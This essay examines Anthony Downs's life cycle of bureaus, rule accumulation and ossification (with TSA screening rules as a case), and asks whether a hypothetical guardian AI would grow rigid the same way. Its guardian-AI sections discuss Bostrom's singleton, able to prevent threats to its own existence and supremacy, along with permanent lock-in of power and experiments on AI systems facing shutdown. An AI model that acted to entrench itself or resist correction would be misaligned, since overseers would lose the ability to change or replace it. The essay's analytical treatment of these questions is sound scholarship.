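# Downs's life cycle of bureaus, the accumulation of rules in ageing agencies, and whether a guardian AI would age the same way

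## Bureaus, written rules and the idea of a guardian AI

In the 1960s the American economist Anthony Downs (1930–2021) set out a general theory of how government agencies and similar organizations behave. It includes a life cycle in which, as they age, these organizations accumulate rules, resist change and attend more and more to their own survival. Half a century later, a few writers on artificial intelligence began to discuss giving a superintelligent machine the permanent job of protecting humanity. Such a machine would have no staff, so whether it would age as Downs's agencies do depends on whether organizations become rigid because of the people in them or because of something any long-lived decision-maker would share.

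If bureaus age because officials protect their careers, a guardian AI should avoid the problem, since it has no career. But it may be just as exposed if bureaus age because they store old decisions that are hard to reopen. Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, offered both kinds of explanation. He assumed that officials act from self-interest at least part of the time, and he described one type, the conserver, who mainly wants security and convenience and therefore opposes change. He also argued that changing the behaviour of any large organization takes so much effort that inertia is a rational response to most proposals, which would be true even if none of its officials were timid.

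### What Downs meant by a bureau

The 1964 paper is a digest. The American Economic Association allowed Downs 3,300 words for a theory that already filled a manuscript of about 180,000, and the full version appeared three years later as *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). The paper does give exact definitions. An organization, for Downs, is a system of consciously coordinated activities of two or more persons, which someone has explicitly created to achieve specific ends. A bureau is an organization that meets four conditions:

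1. It is large, in the sense that its highest-ranking members personally know less than half of the membership. Relations inside it have to be fairly impersonal, and administration becomes a serious problem.
2. Most members work there full time and depend on it for most of their income. They are committed to the job, and the bureau has to compete for them in the labour market.
3. It hires, promotes and keeps people, at least in theory, according to how well they do the job or seem likely to do it. Religion, race and class do not count, and no outside electorate votes members in. Members therefore look to their superiors for advancement.
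4. Most of its output never passes through a market. Nobody outside evaluates it, directly or indirectly, by choosing to pay for it.

The definition covers more than government. Downs's examples include the Roman Catholic Church (apart from the Pope, who is elected), the US State Department, the University of California, the Soviet central planning agency and the Chinese Communist army. General Motors is not a bureau, despite its size, because it sells cars. The public relations department of its Chevrolet division can be one, because the department's output has no market price. Downs estimated that bureaus probably employed over 18 per cent of the American work force. He meant no insult, and wrote "official" instead of "bureaucrat" because readers took "bureaucrat" as abuse.

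The missing market matters most for the question of ageing. A car maker that keeps making a bad model can see the loss in its accounts, and if the loss goes on long enough, the company runs out of money. The head of a bureau has no profit or loss figure for any single activity. A passport office loses no revenue when one of its forms stops serving a purpose. Its managers have to rely on other signs, such as complaints or whether staff followed the procedure, and an obsolete rule can survive for years because keeping it doesn't make any figure worse.

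The lack of a price also directly creates paperwork. One of the "laws" Downs proposed is that requests for a free service rise until they exhaust the agency's capacity. The agency then rations the service through what he called quasi-prices: long delays, demands for favours, and lengthy forms that applicants must complete to qualify.

### What a written rule does for an organization

A written rule stores a past decision so that the next official can apply it without working through the problem again. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, a review of research on how organizations learn, described this process as turning inferences from history into routines that guide behaviour. Their "routines" include written rules but also conventions, technologies and shared beliefs. Members who did not live through the history receive its lesson without the history itself. This is efficient,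 but a clerk who knows a rule and not the reason for it cannot tell when the reason no longer applies.

Rules also reduce the need for deliberation. Levitt and March observed that people in organizations act more by matching procedures to situations than by calculating the consequences of each choice. Downs considered extensive rules a rational response to a bureau's problems of decision-making and communication, given his assumptions that information takes time and money to gather, decision-makers can attend to only a few issues at once, and some uncertainty never goes away.

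Rules also make conduct predictable. Applicants know what to bring, colleagues in other departments know what they will receive, and supervisors know what to check. In *The Dynamics of Formal Organization*, a doctoral thesis on bureaucracy, Osadchiy notes, citing earlier research, that formal rules also add to an organization's legitimacy among the institutions around it.

None of these services depends on who the officials are. Levitt and March wrote that routines are independent of the individuals who carry them out and can survive considerable turnover among them. They also described the competency trap, a way of getting stuck that involves no self-interest. An organization that gets decent results from an inferior procedure uses it more, gets better at it, and so gets even better results. Meanwhile, it has too little practice with the superior procedure to make switching worthwhile. Their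 examples are the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine. Any learner that improves with practice and picks what has worked so far could fall into this trap, although it tends to escape if the new procedure is sufficiently better than the old one.

That supports the more general explanation of rigidity, but it isn't conclusive, because people did much to preserve the old ways in the organizations reviewed. They trained newcomers in those ways, and an office responsible for a policy tended to produce advocates for it. Without those people, an organization might be somewhat less rigid.

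### Rule stock, rule accumulation and ossification

The rule stock of an organization or a legal system is all the written rules in force at a given time. Rule accumulation is the growth of that stock because rules are added faster than they are repealed. As arithmetic:

stock next year = stock this year + rules added − rules repealed

The number of rules in an agency can level off even if it keeps adding them at a steady rate, provided it also repeals a fixed share each year. If it adds ten rules a year and repeals 2 per cent of the total, the total levels off at 500, the point at which it also repeals ten a year. Starting from no rules, it takes about 35 years to get halfway there. But if rules become harder to repeal as they get older, the limit rises or disappears.

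Ossification is the loss of the ability to change behaviour when circumstances change, as rules and commitments build up. It differs from accumulation because an agency may revise a long rulebook every year or be unable to change a short one.

The U.S. Transportation Security Administration (TSA), for example, dates from the months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and has added airport screening rules incident by incident, as its *Timeline* records. In August 2006 British police foiled a plot to blow up at least ten airliners with liquid explosives, and the TSA banned liquids, gels and aerosols from carry-on bags. That month it also began requiring passengers to take off their shoes, nearly five years after Richard Reid tried to set off explosives in his shoes on a flight to Miami. In September it relaxed the liquids ban to a limit of 3.4 ounces per container. In October 2010 British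 and Emirati authorities found bombs in printer cartridges aboard two cargo planes, and by November passengers could not take them into the cabin. Since July 2017 the agency has had special screening procedures for electronics larger than a phone.

The TSA wanted predictability as well as protection from a particular weapon when it made all passengers remove their shoes. Its timeline attributes the rule to intelligence about a continuing threat. Its announcement at the time, preserved in AviationPros' *TSA Adjusts Latest Ban Without Compromising Security* (2006), gave the more administrative reason that a uniform rule would speed up screening and "eliminate confusion for travelers".

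Removing the rules has taken longer. Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the shoe rule on July 8, 2025, after 19 years, saying that screening technology had changed dramatically, according to Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025). The 3.4-ounce limit on liquids was still in force in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles*. Officials were considering an exception for full water bottles for some travellers in PreCheck, the TSA's programme for passengers it has vetted in advance.

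The liquids limit may not be a case of ossification, because it had a technical basis and may still have one. Santana and Grantham-Philips (2025), in *Airport security is poised to finally move on from post-9/11 era*, report that the FBI and other laboratories had found that the tiny amounts that fit into a quart-size bag could not blow up an airliner. The X-ray machines at most airports still have trouble telling one liquid from another. Newer scanners do better, but Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation, thought it could take another decade or more to install them at every American airport. A rule's age only hints at ossification, since an old rule can still be right. Demonstrating ossification requires evidence that circumstances changed and behaviour did not adapt.

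Businesses and governments have nonetheless committed themselves to the limit. Manufacturers sell travel-size bottles and clear toiletry bags to fit it, and many other countries adopted it from late 2006. If only some airports changed it, a traveller could fly out with a full-size bottle of shampoo and not be able to bring it home.

The TSA has also relaxed the rule when it had to. Its original total ban lasted about six weeks, during which passengers checked so many more bags that they strained the airlines' baggage systems. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, it allowed each passenger 12 ounces of hand sanitizer "until further notice", and it returned to 3.4 ounces when the public health emergency ended in May 2023. Levitt and March had described this practice in general terms. Organizations declare that certain exceptions are not precedents, so the exceptions don't count as reasons to decide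 similar cases the same way. This gives organizations flexibility in the short run without changing the rule in the long run.

### The guardian AI and the singleton

A guardian AI is a hypothetical superintelligent system, far more capable than any human, with the lasting task of protecting humanity from catastrophe. The usual argument for one is that advancing technology will make it easier to destroy a civilization, and that human institutions are too slow and divided to stop every attempt. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) discussed an early version in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* and thought that some form of "AI Nanny" might well be the best path forward. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) had already defined a broader concept, the singleton, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to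 its own existence and supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine could be one. A guardian AI need not be a singleton, since governments might keep the power to overrule or replace it. But a guardian strong enough to stop any catastrophe, including one that a government was about to cause, would come close to being one.

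Under Downs's definition, a guardian AI is not a bureau, or even an organization, because it does not consist of two or more persons. It also has no payroll or promotions. Like a bureau, though, it would have no market for its output, since nobody would buy its protection in a voluntary exchange. If it worked perfectly, the only evidence of its success would be the absence of disasters, so it would be hard for anyone, including the guardian, to know which of its precautions had been necessary.

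A guardian AI might well keep rules, too. Levitt and March noted in 1988 that computers make routines easier to record and more reliable to retrieve, but they called the reliability a mixed blessing. People who forget or misapply a procedure sometimes discover a better one by accident, and the expert systems of that time removed such accidents. Today's AI systems work very differently, so this is at most a reason to investigate whether a guardian AI would have the same problem. Bostrom warned against assuming that a singleton would have the rigidity, lack of imagination and appetite for power that people associate with large bureaucracies. He thought some singletons might have these traits and others might not, but he did not say what would decide it, and the dispute has continued since.

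### Why ageing would matter more without rivals or successors

Bostrom listed several things that can limit the damage when an ordinary state stagnates: competitors may overtake it, other states may invade or intervene, some of its people may leave, foreign technology may filter in, and the sight of more flourishing societies may inspire reform. None of these would operate in a singleton that had gone bad. He thought a singleton might even be "perpetually stable" if it had the technology to prevent every internal challenge. But he allowed that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it to reduce this risk.

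Succession has a similar effect over time. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists ageing and death among the past sources of instability in institutions, along with foreign intervention and technological or social changes that favour new values. A founder's fixed ideas weaken when the founder dies, but software has no natural lifespan. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that new inventions would stop upsetting established powers once nothing major was left to invent, and that AI forecasting would make those in power much less likely to lose their influence through a simple mistake.

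Research on ordinary organizations lends this some support. Levitt and March reported that powerful organizations are less inclined to learn from experience, and less competent at it, because they can ignore competition. They also said that rare events with grave consequences are especially hard to learn from, because there are few cases and people quarrel over blame. A guardian AI meant to prevent catastrophes would have almost only such events to learn from. It would also have no second guardian, following different rules, to compare itself with.

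### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on these questions is uneven. Downs derived definite predictions from assumptions about officials, but only the records of actual agencies can show whether those predictions hold. Historians have followed single agencies over decades, and political scientists have estimated how long agencies last. Researchers have counted rules to measure their accumulation, although page counts are a poor measure of how tightly regulations bind people. Attempts at repeal come closest to testing ossification, because they show whether a government can reduce the number of rules when it tries.

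Researchers have run experiments on present AI systems that accumulate instructions and memories, or that face being shut down. These systems have no human staff, so they can help separate the two explanations of rigidity. But none has stayed in one role for decades or operated without human supervisors. Nobody has built a guardian AI, so claims about how one would behave rest on argument alone.

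## Downs's theory of how a bureau ages

Downs summarised the whole life cycle in one paragraph of his 1964 paper. Once a bureau exists, it rarely dies. As it ages, it becomes more efficient, acquires more rules, puts maintaining its own structure ahead of doing its job, becomes harder to change and takes on a wider range of work. Downs gave his reasoning in his 1967 book. Most of it follows from a few assumptions, some about self-interested people and others that would hold for any decision-maker with limited time.

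### The assumptions

Downs assumes that officials are rational in the economist's narrow sense. They pursue a goal less as it takes more time, effort or money to reach, and more as it takes less. They want power, income, prestige, security and convenience for themselves. They may also be loyal to an idea, an institution or the nation, take pride in good work, and wish to serve the public interest as they see it. Officials differ in how much weight they give each motive.

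Because gathering information takes time and attention is limited, a superior cannot watch everything subordinates do and has to rely on their reports. Downs thought that officials inevitably distort the information they pass upwards, and that in a tall hierarchy the distortions often add up instead of cancelling out. The people at the top may then get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. Orders also change on the way down, because each level interprets them to its own benefit. Self-interest makes this worse, but some information would be lost even without it, because an honest manager with ten honest subordinates still has to condense ten reports into one.

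Downs also assumed that a bureau's internal structure and its surroundings can only be explained together. This matters for the life cycle because the initial push for a bureau to grow usually comes from outside it.

### Five types of official

Two of Downs's five types of official care only about themselves. Climbers want as much power, income and prestige as they can get. They can pursue these by winning promotion, enlarging their current job, or leaving for a better one. Conservers want security and convenience. Downs defined security as keeping one's present power, income and prestige, so a conserver has little to gain from a reorganization and something to lose.

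The other three types mix self-interest with loyalty to something larger, and they differ in how large it is. Zealots are loyal to a narrow policy or idea. Downs's example was Billy Mitchell, the American officer who campaigned for military aircraft. Advocates are loyal to a broader field, such as naval warfare, or to an organization, such as Harvard University. They judge proposals within it impartially and take its side against outsiders. Statesmen are loyal to the nation or society as a whole, like the ideal officials in textbooks, though they too enjoy influence.

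In *Anthony Downs on Personalities within Organizations*, the economist Arnold Kling recognized all of these from his years at the Federal Reserve and at Freddie Mac, the American mortgage company. He became a zealot at Freddie Mac for using credit scores and statistical appraisals to decide on loans. Friends of his were advocates who defended the company's position on capital to Congress and regulators. The statesmen thought mainly about the company's role in keeping mortgages available, and one colleague, half respectfully, called them "housers".

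An official's type can change. According to Wikisum's *Downs*, an archived set of graduate students' notes, the 1967 book lists three influences on it: the official's personality, the pressures of the post, and the chance of getting what that type of person wants. An ambitious person leans towards climbing, but may settle for protecting what he or she already has if no promotions are available.

Peirce (1981), in *Bureaucratic Politics and the Labor Market*, objected that the five descriptions seem accurate but "rationalize everything and predict nothing". To forecast what a bureau will do, an analyst would first need a psychological examination of everyone in it. The objection is serious for any forecast about a named official, since observers can wait to see whether the official acts before choosing between "zealot" and "conserver". It does less damage to the life cycle, for which Downs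 needed to claim only that fast growth raises the share of climbers and stagnation raises the share of conservers. Researchers could test that from records of hiring, promotion and departure, without examining anyone's motives.

### How a bureau starts and why it grows

A bureau can begin in four ways. The followers of a remarkable leader may build an organization to carry on the leader's work, a process the sociologist Max Weber called the routinization of charisma. Powerful groups may create a bureau from nothing to do a particular job. Campbell's *The Way of Bureaucracy* (2013) gives the agencies of the New Deal, the American reform programme of the 1930s, as examples. A section of an existing bureau may split off, or a few zealots outside any bureau may develop a new idea and win support for it.

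However a bureau begins, advocates or zealots dominate it at first, according to Campbell's summary of Downs's 1967 book. A new bureau may close within a year or two, so it offers little to people who mainly want security, and it has few senior posts for the ambitious. Those who join early therefore tend to believe in the work.

If outsiders want more of what the bureau does, it expands and creates senior posts, which attract climbers. The share of zealots falls, and the general level of talent rises for a time. Climbers who depend on new posts for promotion have reason to press for further expansion, and their ability helps them get it.

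Several things slow a bureau's growth. Downs described bureaus as constantly defending and extending a "territory" of policy, so a bureau that expands eventually runs into others that regard the same work as theirs. He also proposed as laws that leaders' control weakens and coordination becomes poorer as an organization grows. Impressive results are harder to produce once the most obvious problems are solved, and legislators who paid for early successes may not pay for later, smaller ones. As growth slows and fewer new posts open, climbers look elsewhere, and the bureau loses some of the people who were best at winning money for it, which slows growth further.

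### The age lump

Fast growth also leaves a bureau with a large group of people who joined at about the same time. Downs called this group the age lump, and an example with invented numbers shows how it blocks promotion.

Suppose a bureau grows from 500 to 1,000 staff in three years and then stops growing, while 4 per cent of the staff leave each year. During the expansion it fills about 167 new posts a year and replaces about 30 people who leave, so it has nearly 200 openings a year. After the expansion, promotion and recruitment together depend on about 40 vacancies a year. After 20 years, about 44 per cent of the 500 recruits (0.96²⁰), or 221 people, are still there.

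A junior official's chance of promotion falls proportionally further than the number of vacancies. Suppose one post in five is supervisory and the bureau fills them all from within. While the bureau was growing, about 39 supervisory posts opened up each year for some 600 juniors, a chance of roughly one in fifteen. Once growth stops, eight open up each year for 800 juniors, a chance of one in a hundred.

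People who care about promotion have more reason to leave under these conditions than people who care about security. Suppose that 300 of the 500 recruits were climbers, who leave at 6 per cent a year, and 200 were conservers, who leave at 1 per cent. The overall rate in the first year is still 4 per cent. After twenty years about 87 climbers and 164 conservers remain, so the climbers' share has fallen from 60 per cent to 35 per cent even though no climber has become a conserver. If some of the remaining climbers also give up and become conservers, which Downs expected, the share falls further.

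Downs concluded from this that all organizations tend to become more conservative as they get older, unless they go through periods of very rapid growth or high internal turnover. He called this the Law of Increasing Conservatism. The same arithmetic explains both exceptions. Renewed rapid growth would create senior posts and bring in climbers again. With annual turnover of 15 per cent instead of 4 per cent, the invented bureau would have 150 vacancies a year, and only about 4 per cent of the original recruits would still be there after 20 years.

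The lump is also temporary. If the recruits joined at about 30 and retire at 65, the 120 or so who stayed to the end leave within about three years, doubling the usual number of vacancies. A bureau that was rigid only because of its staff should therefore become less rigid a generation after it stopped growing. If it is still rigid once the lump has gone, something other than its old members must be responsible, such as its rules, which remain when staff retire.

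Kling's recollections fit part of the theory. Freddie Mac was growing fast and full of climbers when he joined. The Federal Reserve is harder to fit to it, because its many job titles attract climbers, yet he considered it a conserver institution at heart. About ten years after he left Freddie Mac, it moved into much riskier mortgages, which he attributed to climbers who wanted to lead new initiatives and statesmen who wanted to help people whom lenders had neglected. The results were bad for the borrowers, the company and the country. This is one insider's account of two organizations, but it suggests that a mature organization may still contain enough climbers to change course, and not necessarily for the better.

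### Promotion as a filter

Downs's conservers oppose change because they fear losing something. The economist Joseph Harrington explained the rise of rigid leaders without assuming any such fear. In *The Social Selection of Flexible and Rigid Agents* (1998), he examined which people a hierarchy promotes when they differ in how they respond to circumstances. In *Rigidity of Social Systems* (1999), he added a way for newcomers to learn from those at the top.

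The model has two kinds of situation, one common and one rare, and each calls for a different action. Flexible people always choose the action that suits the situation, while rigid people do the same thing every time. At each level of the hierarchy, people meet in pairs and face one situation. If only one chooses the right action, that person moves up. If both do, the one who has used that action more often moves up, because practice improves skill, and a coin toss settles ties. The loser of each pairing leaves the organization.

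Suppose the common situation arises 60 per cent of the time, and a flexible person who has so far met only that situation competes against a rigid person who specializes in it. They are equally practised at the common situation, so each has an even chance of winning there, and the flexible person wins in the rare situation. Overall, the flexible person has a 70 per cent chance of winning (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4). Once flexible people have met the rare situation, they have had less practice at the common one than the rigid specialist, so they lose whenever the common situation arises, which is 60 per cent of the time.

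Flexibility is therefore an advantage near the bottom and a handicap higher up, where almost everyone has met both situations. The share of flexible people may rise over the first few levels and then fall. Harrington proved that the share of rigid specialists at the top approaches 100 per cent as the number of levels increases, as long as there were some at the beginning, however few. Those leaders got there by being very good at the usual job, and they are not timid or lazy.

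In the 1999 model, each newcomer copies one randomly chosen person from the top level. Newcomers can see what that person did and in which situations, but not which rule the person was following. If the record fits both rules, they follow their own inclination.

Harrington illustrated how this favours rigidity with a hierarchy of 15 levels. If everybody starts out flexible, 35 per cent of those who reach the top have met only the common situation, compared with about 0.1 per cent by luck alone. They rose partly because that history gave them more practice. Newcomers cannot tell them from rigid people, and a newcomer who leans towards rigidity will copy their apparent rigidity. If everybody starts out rigid, their histories do not affect their promotion. About 99.9 per cent of those at the top have at some point plainly done the wrong thing for the situation, so even newcomers who would rather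 be flexible learn that rigidity is how people get ahead.

As a result, a rigid norm is better able than a flexible one to survive when most newcomers lean the other way. When every newcomer leaned towards flexibility, rigid behaviour could still dominate under more than half of the combinations of conditions Harrington tried. When at least 80 per cent leaned towards rigidity, flexible behaviour dominated only if the two situations were almost equally common. Flatter hierarchies favoured flexibility. More frequent change usually did too, but in a very stable environment a little more change could have the opposite effect, because it gave rigid people more chances to show that they were rigid.

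All this depends on people competing for promotion, with practice as the tie-breaker. Harrington got similar results when the more experienced person won only 70, 80 or 90 per cent of ties. García-Martínez (2010), in *The Role of Selectivity in Hierarchical Social Systems*, used a version with two types, each of which succeeds in different situations, and in which experience doesn't count. Moderately strict promotion eliminated the type that succeeds less often, but very strict promotion could preserve it.

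The reason is that a rare type competes mainly against the common one. Suppose that the common type succeeds in half of all situations, that the rare type succeeds in 30 per cent, all of them situations where the common type fails, and that the hierarchy promotes at most one successful person from each pair. Someone of the common type, paired with another of the same type, succeeds half the time and then has an even chance of promotion, so they move up 25 per cent of the time. Someone of the rare type, paired with the common type, moves up 30 per cent of the time. The rare type therefore spreads until it makes up one-eighth of the population. So promotion doesn't always produce uniform leaders, and Harrington's result applies best where long practice at one task decides careers.

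Harrington left open whether a rigid organization would survive competition from flexible ones. The question is less pressing for a bureau, because it doesn't sell its output and can't lose customers to a rival that adapts faster.

### Efficiency, rules and the cost of change

Downs put greater efficiency first in his list of what happens to bureaus as they age, ahead of rules and inertia, though descriptions of the life cycle often leave it out. Officials who have handled thousands of applications make fewer mistakes than beginners, know which office holds which file, and have seen most of the odd cases before. An old bureau may therefore be better than a young one at the work it has always done, but worse at anything new. Levitt and March describe a similar effect in their competency trap, in which practice with an inferior procedure makes an organization better at using it and so makes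 switching less attractive.

Written rules are one way a bureau learns, and they can save a lot of time. If a decision takes two hours from scratch but ten minutes with a rule, and the rule takes 40 hours to draft and approve, the rule saves time from the 22nd case onwards. A bureau that expects hundreds of such cases would waste public money by not writing the rule, and as new kinds of case keep arriving, the rules come to cover more and more of them. Downs's argument is about why agencies would add rules, and how fast they do so has to be measured.

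Changing the rules later takes much more effort than writing them. Suppose a bureau with 1,000 staff could adopt a procedure that would save 1,000 hours of work a year, but everyone would need two days of training to use it. The training would take 16,000 hours, so the bureau would need 16 years to recover the time. Even a director with no concern for his or her own career might well refuse the change. Downs considered this the normal case, which is why he called inertia rational.

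That calculation doesn't depend on staff being selfish. Changing the rules also tends to get harder as a bureau ages. Anyone who adds or amends a rule ought to check it against the existing ones, which takes about ten times as long with 500 rules as with 50. Other offices, applicants and companies will also have arranged their work around the old procedure, as the makers of travel-size bottles did around the TSA's limit on liquids.

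The word "rational" is ambiguous, though. Downs went on to say that much of what people condemn in bureaucrats consists of rational responses "to the incentives facing them". Hours spent on training are a loss to the public as well as to the bureau. But officials can also lose personally, for example in rank when a reorganization abolishes their section, and resisting for that reason is just as rational in Downs's sense. The two refusals look alike to an outsider, especially since the official has every reason to mention only the training.

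Inertia can also leave an organization badly out of date even when each decision to resist change is defensible. Suppose that 20 different improvements would each save 1,000 hours a year, and that the bureau rejects each one because it would take 16 years to recover the hours spent adopting it. If staff could learn all 20 in one week of training that took 40,000 hours of their time, the bureau would recover those hours in two years. Somebody would have to notice this and compare the whole package with the present arrangements, which people with limited attention seldom do.

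### From doing the job to keeping the bureau going

According to Downs, ageing bureaus "shift their goals from performing their functions well to maintaining their organizational structures". This claim differs from the one about inertia, because a bureau that is mainly trying to maintain itself may readily take up a new job if the old one disappears, while an inert bureau goes on doing the old job in the old way.

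Older bureaus will change their purpose to survive, mainly because of their officials' self-interest. Officials' income, rank and security depend on the bureau's continued existence, whatever it does. At the start, many of them are zealots or advocates who joined for the sake of the function and would see little point in a bureau that had abandoned it. After a few decades, more of them have 20 years' service, skills that other employers may not want, and a pension to think about. They have more to lose if the bureau closes than if it changes its purpose. Downs also expected older bureaus to expand the scope of their functions, which makes them less dependent on any single one. In his 1967 book he concluded that "the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die". Carpenter and Lewis call this the conventional wisdom in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, and researchers can test it against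 survival records.

The American sociologist Robert Merton had described another way an organization can lose sight of its purpose, one that depends much less on what officials stand to gain. His essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940, reproduced in *Sociological Theory*) introduces the weaknesses of bureaucracy with the economist Thorstein Veblen's term "trained incapacity", which means training that becomes a handicap when conditions change. A bureaucracy needs its staff to behave reliably, so it teaches them to follow the rules strictly and, to be safe, instils more devotion than the work requires. Officials then come to value the rules for their own sake. Merton called this process displacement of goals, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". When a case arises that nobody foresaw when the rules were written, officials apply them anyway, and the habits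 that made the organization efficient in general make it fail in that case.

Merton's best-known example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot of Admiral Richard Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. The Department of Labor ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he went on an American ship as a member of an American expedition. The rule was presumably meant to ensure that applicants were attached to the United States, but the officials applied it against a man who had been away serving the country.

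None of the officials in that case needed to fear for his job. Merton's account requires only that people learn what their organization trains them to do and keep doing it where it no longer makes sense. He thought careers added to the problem, since promotion by seniority and pensions reward conformity and make people timid, but the central mechanism is a kind of overlearning. This can happen in an organization of any age, because a new recruit can overlearn a rule in a year. An older organization has more rules to overlearn and fewer people who remember what each was for.

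Goal displacement can therefore take two forms, which may lead officials to act in opposite ways. Merton's officials would stick to the residence rule even if it brought public ridicule on the department, while Downs's would quickly drop it if the ridicule threatened their budget. If an agency abandons its procedures whenever its funding is at stake, but at no other time, that is some evidence of self-interest. An agency that keeps to them even when doing so harms it looks more like the kind Merton described.

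### The rigidity cycle

Downs used the Law of Increasing Conservatism to explain why officials come to prefer the status quo. He used the rigidity cycle to explain how a bureau may be unable to act even when its leaders want it to.

The process begins with growth. More staff usually means more levels, and reports lose information at each one. If every level passed on 90 per cent of what mattered (another invented figure), the head of a bureau would learn about 53 per cent of it after six levels. Orders also lose accuracy on the way down. Downs thought that in a tall enough hierarchy, much of what low-level officials do could be unrelated to the aims of those at the top, and that every senior official knows this and dreads an outside investigation.

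So the people at the top try to regain control. They ask for more reports, issue more detailed rules, and require their own approval for more kinds of decision. They may also set up a special office to check on the others. One of Downs's laws was that any attempt to control one complex organization tends to generate another. His examples were the Bureau of the Budget and the General Accounting Office, which watched over the rest of the American government. Conflict also moves power upwards, because sections that cannot agree refer the matter to their superiors.

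In Campbell's account of the cycle, officials find it harder to get anything done the further they are from the person who must give final approval. Suppose that a bureau of 500 people produces 500 decisions a week and that 4 per cent of them go to the director, who has time for 40. The director settles all 20. The bureau then doubles in size, and after an embarrassing mistake the director asks to see 10 per cent of decisions. Now 100 arrive each week, so the queue grows by 60 a week. Staff lower down wait longer and spend some of that time writing reports to justify their requests. If the delays cause new mistakes, these become a reason for still more control.

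Limited attention is enough to produce the queue, even if everyone involved is honest and hard-working. Self-interest makes it longer, because an official who sends a difficult decision upwards cannot be blamed for it, and conservers value that. Downs thought the cycle was present to some degree in all bureaus, but most likely in totalitarian countries and in bureaus that serve a democratic public only indirectly. In those settings, fewer people outside the bureau can complain about the delay and be heard.

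Leaders can reduce the problem from within. Downs defended practices that look wasteful, such as getting the same information through two separate channels or talking directly to people several levels down, because they let senior officials learn how distorted the official reports are. A director who can check reports independently has less need to approve everything personally.

When a bureau has become too rigid to take on something urgent and new, Downs's remedy was for its leadership to set up a separate organization outside the old hierarchy, with staff chosen for the task and freedom from the usual controls. The new organization can move fast because it is small, has few rules and attracts people who believe in the project. If this young bureau succeeds, it will grow, take on climbers, acquire rules and in time need the same controls, which is why Downs called the process a cycle.

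Starting a new bureau gets the urgent work done but does not fix the old one, which usually keeps its staff and rules. It also adds another organization to coordinate. It works only if someone above or outside the old bureau can see that it has stopped responding and has the authority and money to start another.

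## Agency histories and survival records

Other scholars had described ageing agencies before Downs did. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the American political scientist Marver Bernstein followed the federal commissions that regulate railways, airlines and other industries from youth to old age. *Modelling the growth (and decline) of federal agencies and programs* (Bassein and Schulman, 1985) summarizes the pattern that he and like-minded writers described. A young commission has flexible procedures and enthusiastic staff, who take risks in pursuit of a definite idea of the public interest. By old age its formal rules have made it rigid and its staff have lost their sense of mission. It may also have come to serve the industry it is supposed to control, which is known as capture.

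An industry can also capture the commission that regulates it. Companies keep lobbying long after the public has lost interest, so the commission's decisions may drift towards what the industry wants even if its officials never become more timid.

### Regulators that did not age as expected

The US Atomic Energy Commission seemed captured by the nuclear industry from the start, because Congress had told it to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. The Federal Trade Commission and the Food and Drug Administration became vigorous regulators again as older agencies. Bassein and Schulman mention these cases only in passing, but a few exceptions are enough to refute the idea that every regulator passes from vigour to capture.

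The exceptions are weaker evidence against Downs. He did not claim that bureaus start out independent of industry, and he expected an old bureau to become less conservative if it grew very fast or replaced much of its staff. The two revivals would contradict him only if they happened without either change. In 1978, critics of the life cycle also cited the zeal of newer regulators, such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Both were less than ten years old, so Bernstein and Downs would have expected that zeal.

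Bassein and Schulman complained mainly that nobody could test the life-cycle theory properly. Its proponents described the two ends of the cycle but only sketched the stages between. They gave no measurable signs of which stage an agency had reached, and did not say how long a stage should last or what would speed it up.

The reasoning in agency histories also tended to be circular. If a commission approves every fare increase that airlines request, an analyst might conclude that the airlines have captured it, infer that it must be in old age, and then use old age to explain the approvals. To avoid this, the analyst would have to determine the commission's stage from something other than its decisions, such as its staff's average length of service, and then check whether commissions at that stage favour the industry.

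### Budgets that rise and fall

Bassein and Schulman suspected that budgets swing around a trend rather than simply growing by a small amount each year. From government accounts, they collected staff numbers and inflation-adjusted annual spending for 1945 to 1981, covering 17 broad policy areas, 37 federal departments and agencies, and 15 programmes within agencies.

To find the trend, the two researchers marked the points where growth switched between speeding up and slowing down, and drew a smooth curve through them. They then measured how many years in a row the slope of the curve and the size of the swings stayed nearly constant. Random changes can also look like a cycle, so they made artificial budgets by shuffling yearly percentage changes like those in the real ones. The slope stayed nearly constant for an average of at least 3.5 years in 24 per cent of the real series, but in only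 4 per cent of the artificial ones. The swings were also steadier in the real series. The researchers concluded with 99 per cent confidence that the patterns were not random, but they could not reliably measure the length of a cycle.

NASA's budget rose steeply from 1961 to 1966 and fell steeply from 1967 to 1973. A theory of ageing would not easily explain such a sudden reversal in an agency founded in 1958. Bassein and Schulman attributed the reversal to the balance between an agency's supporters and opponents.

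They also found that in programmes Congress funds by annual vote, the upper limit of the swings stayed steady for about five years on average, and the lower limit for about two. They inferred that officials and the people running rival programmes watch growth closely and resist it, because expansion disrupts routines and reopens old disputes over responsibilities. That resistance would fit Downs's conservers better than his climbers. In benefit programmes such as social security, which pay out without an annual vote, the lower limit was steadier, at nearly nine years. The most likely reason is that legislators step in to protect recipients.

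These motives are guesses based on the shapes of curves. The series are also organized by calendar year rather than agency age, and they measure size, which is a poor guide to rigidity because an agency can double its budget without repealing a rule. The results count against a simple life cycle of one rise followed by a long plateau, but they don't show whether agencies become harder to change.

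### Two counts of dead agencies

An agency's survival is easier to record than its rigidity. The American political scientist Herbert Kaufman made the first systematic count in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), comparing the organizations within the US federal executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of the 175 that existed in 1923, 148 remained in 1973 and 27 (15 per cent) had gone, a loss of about a third of 1 per cent a year. Another 246 had appeared by 1973, bringing the total to 394.

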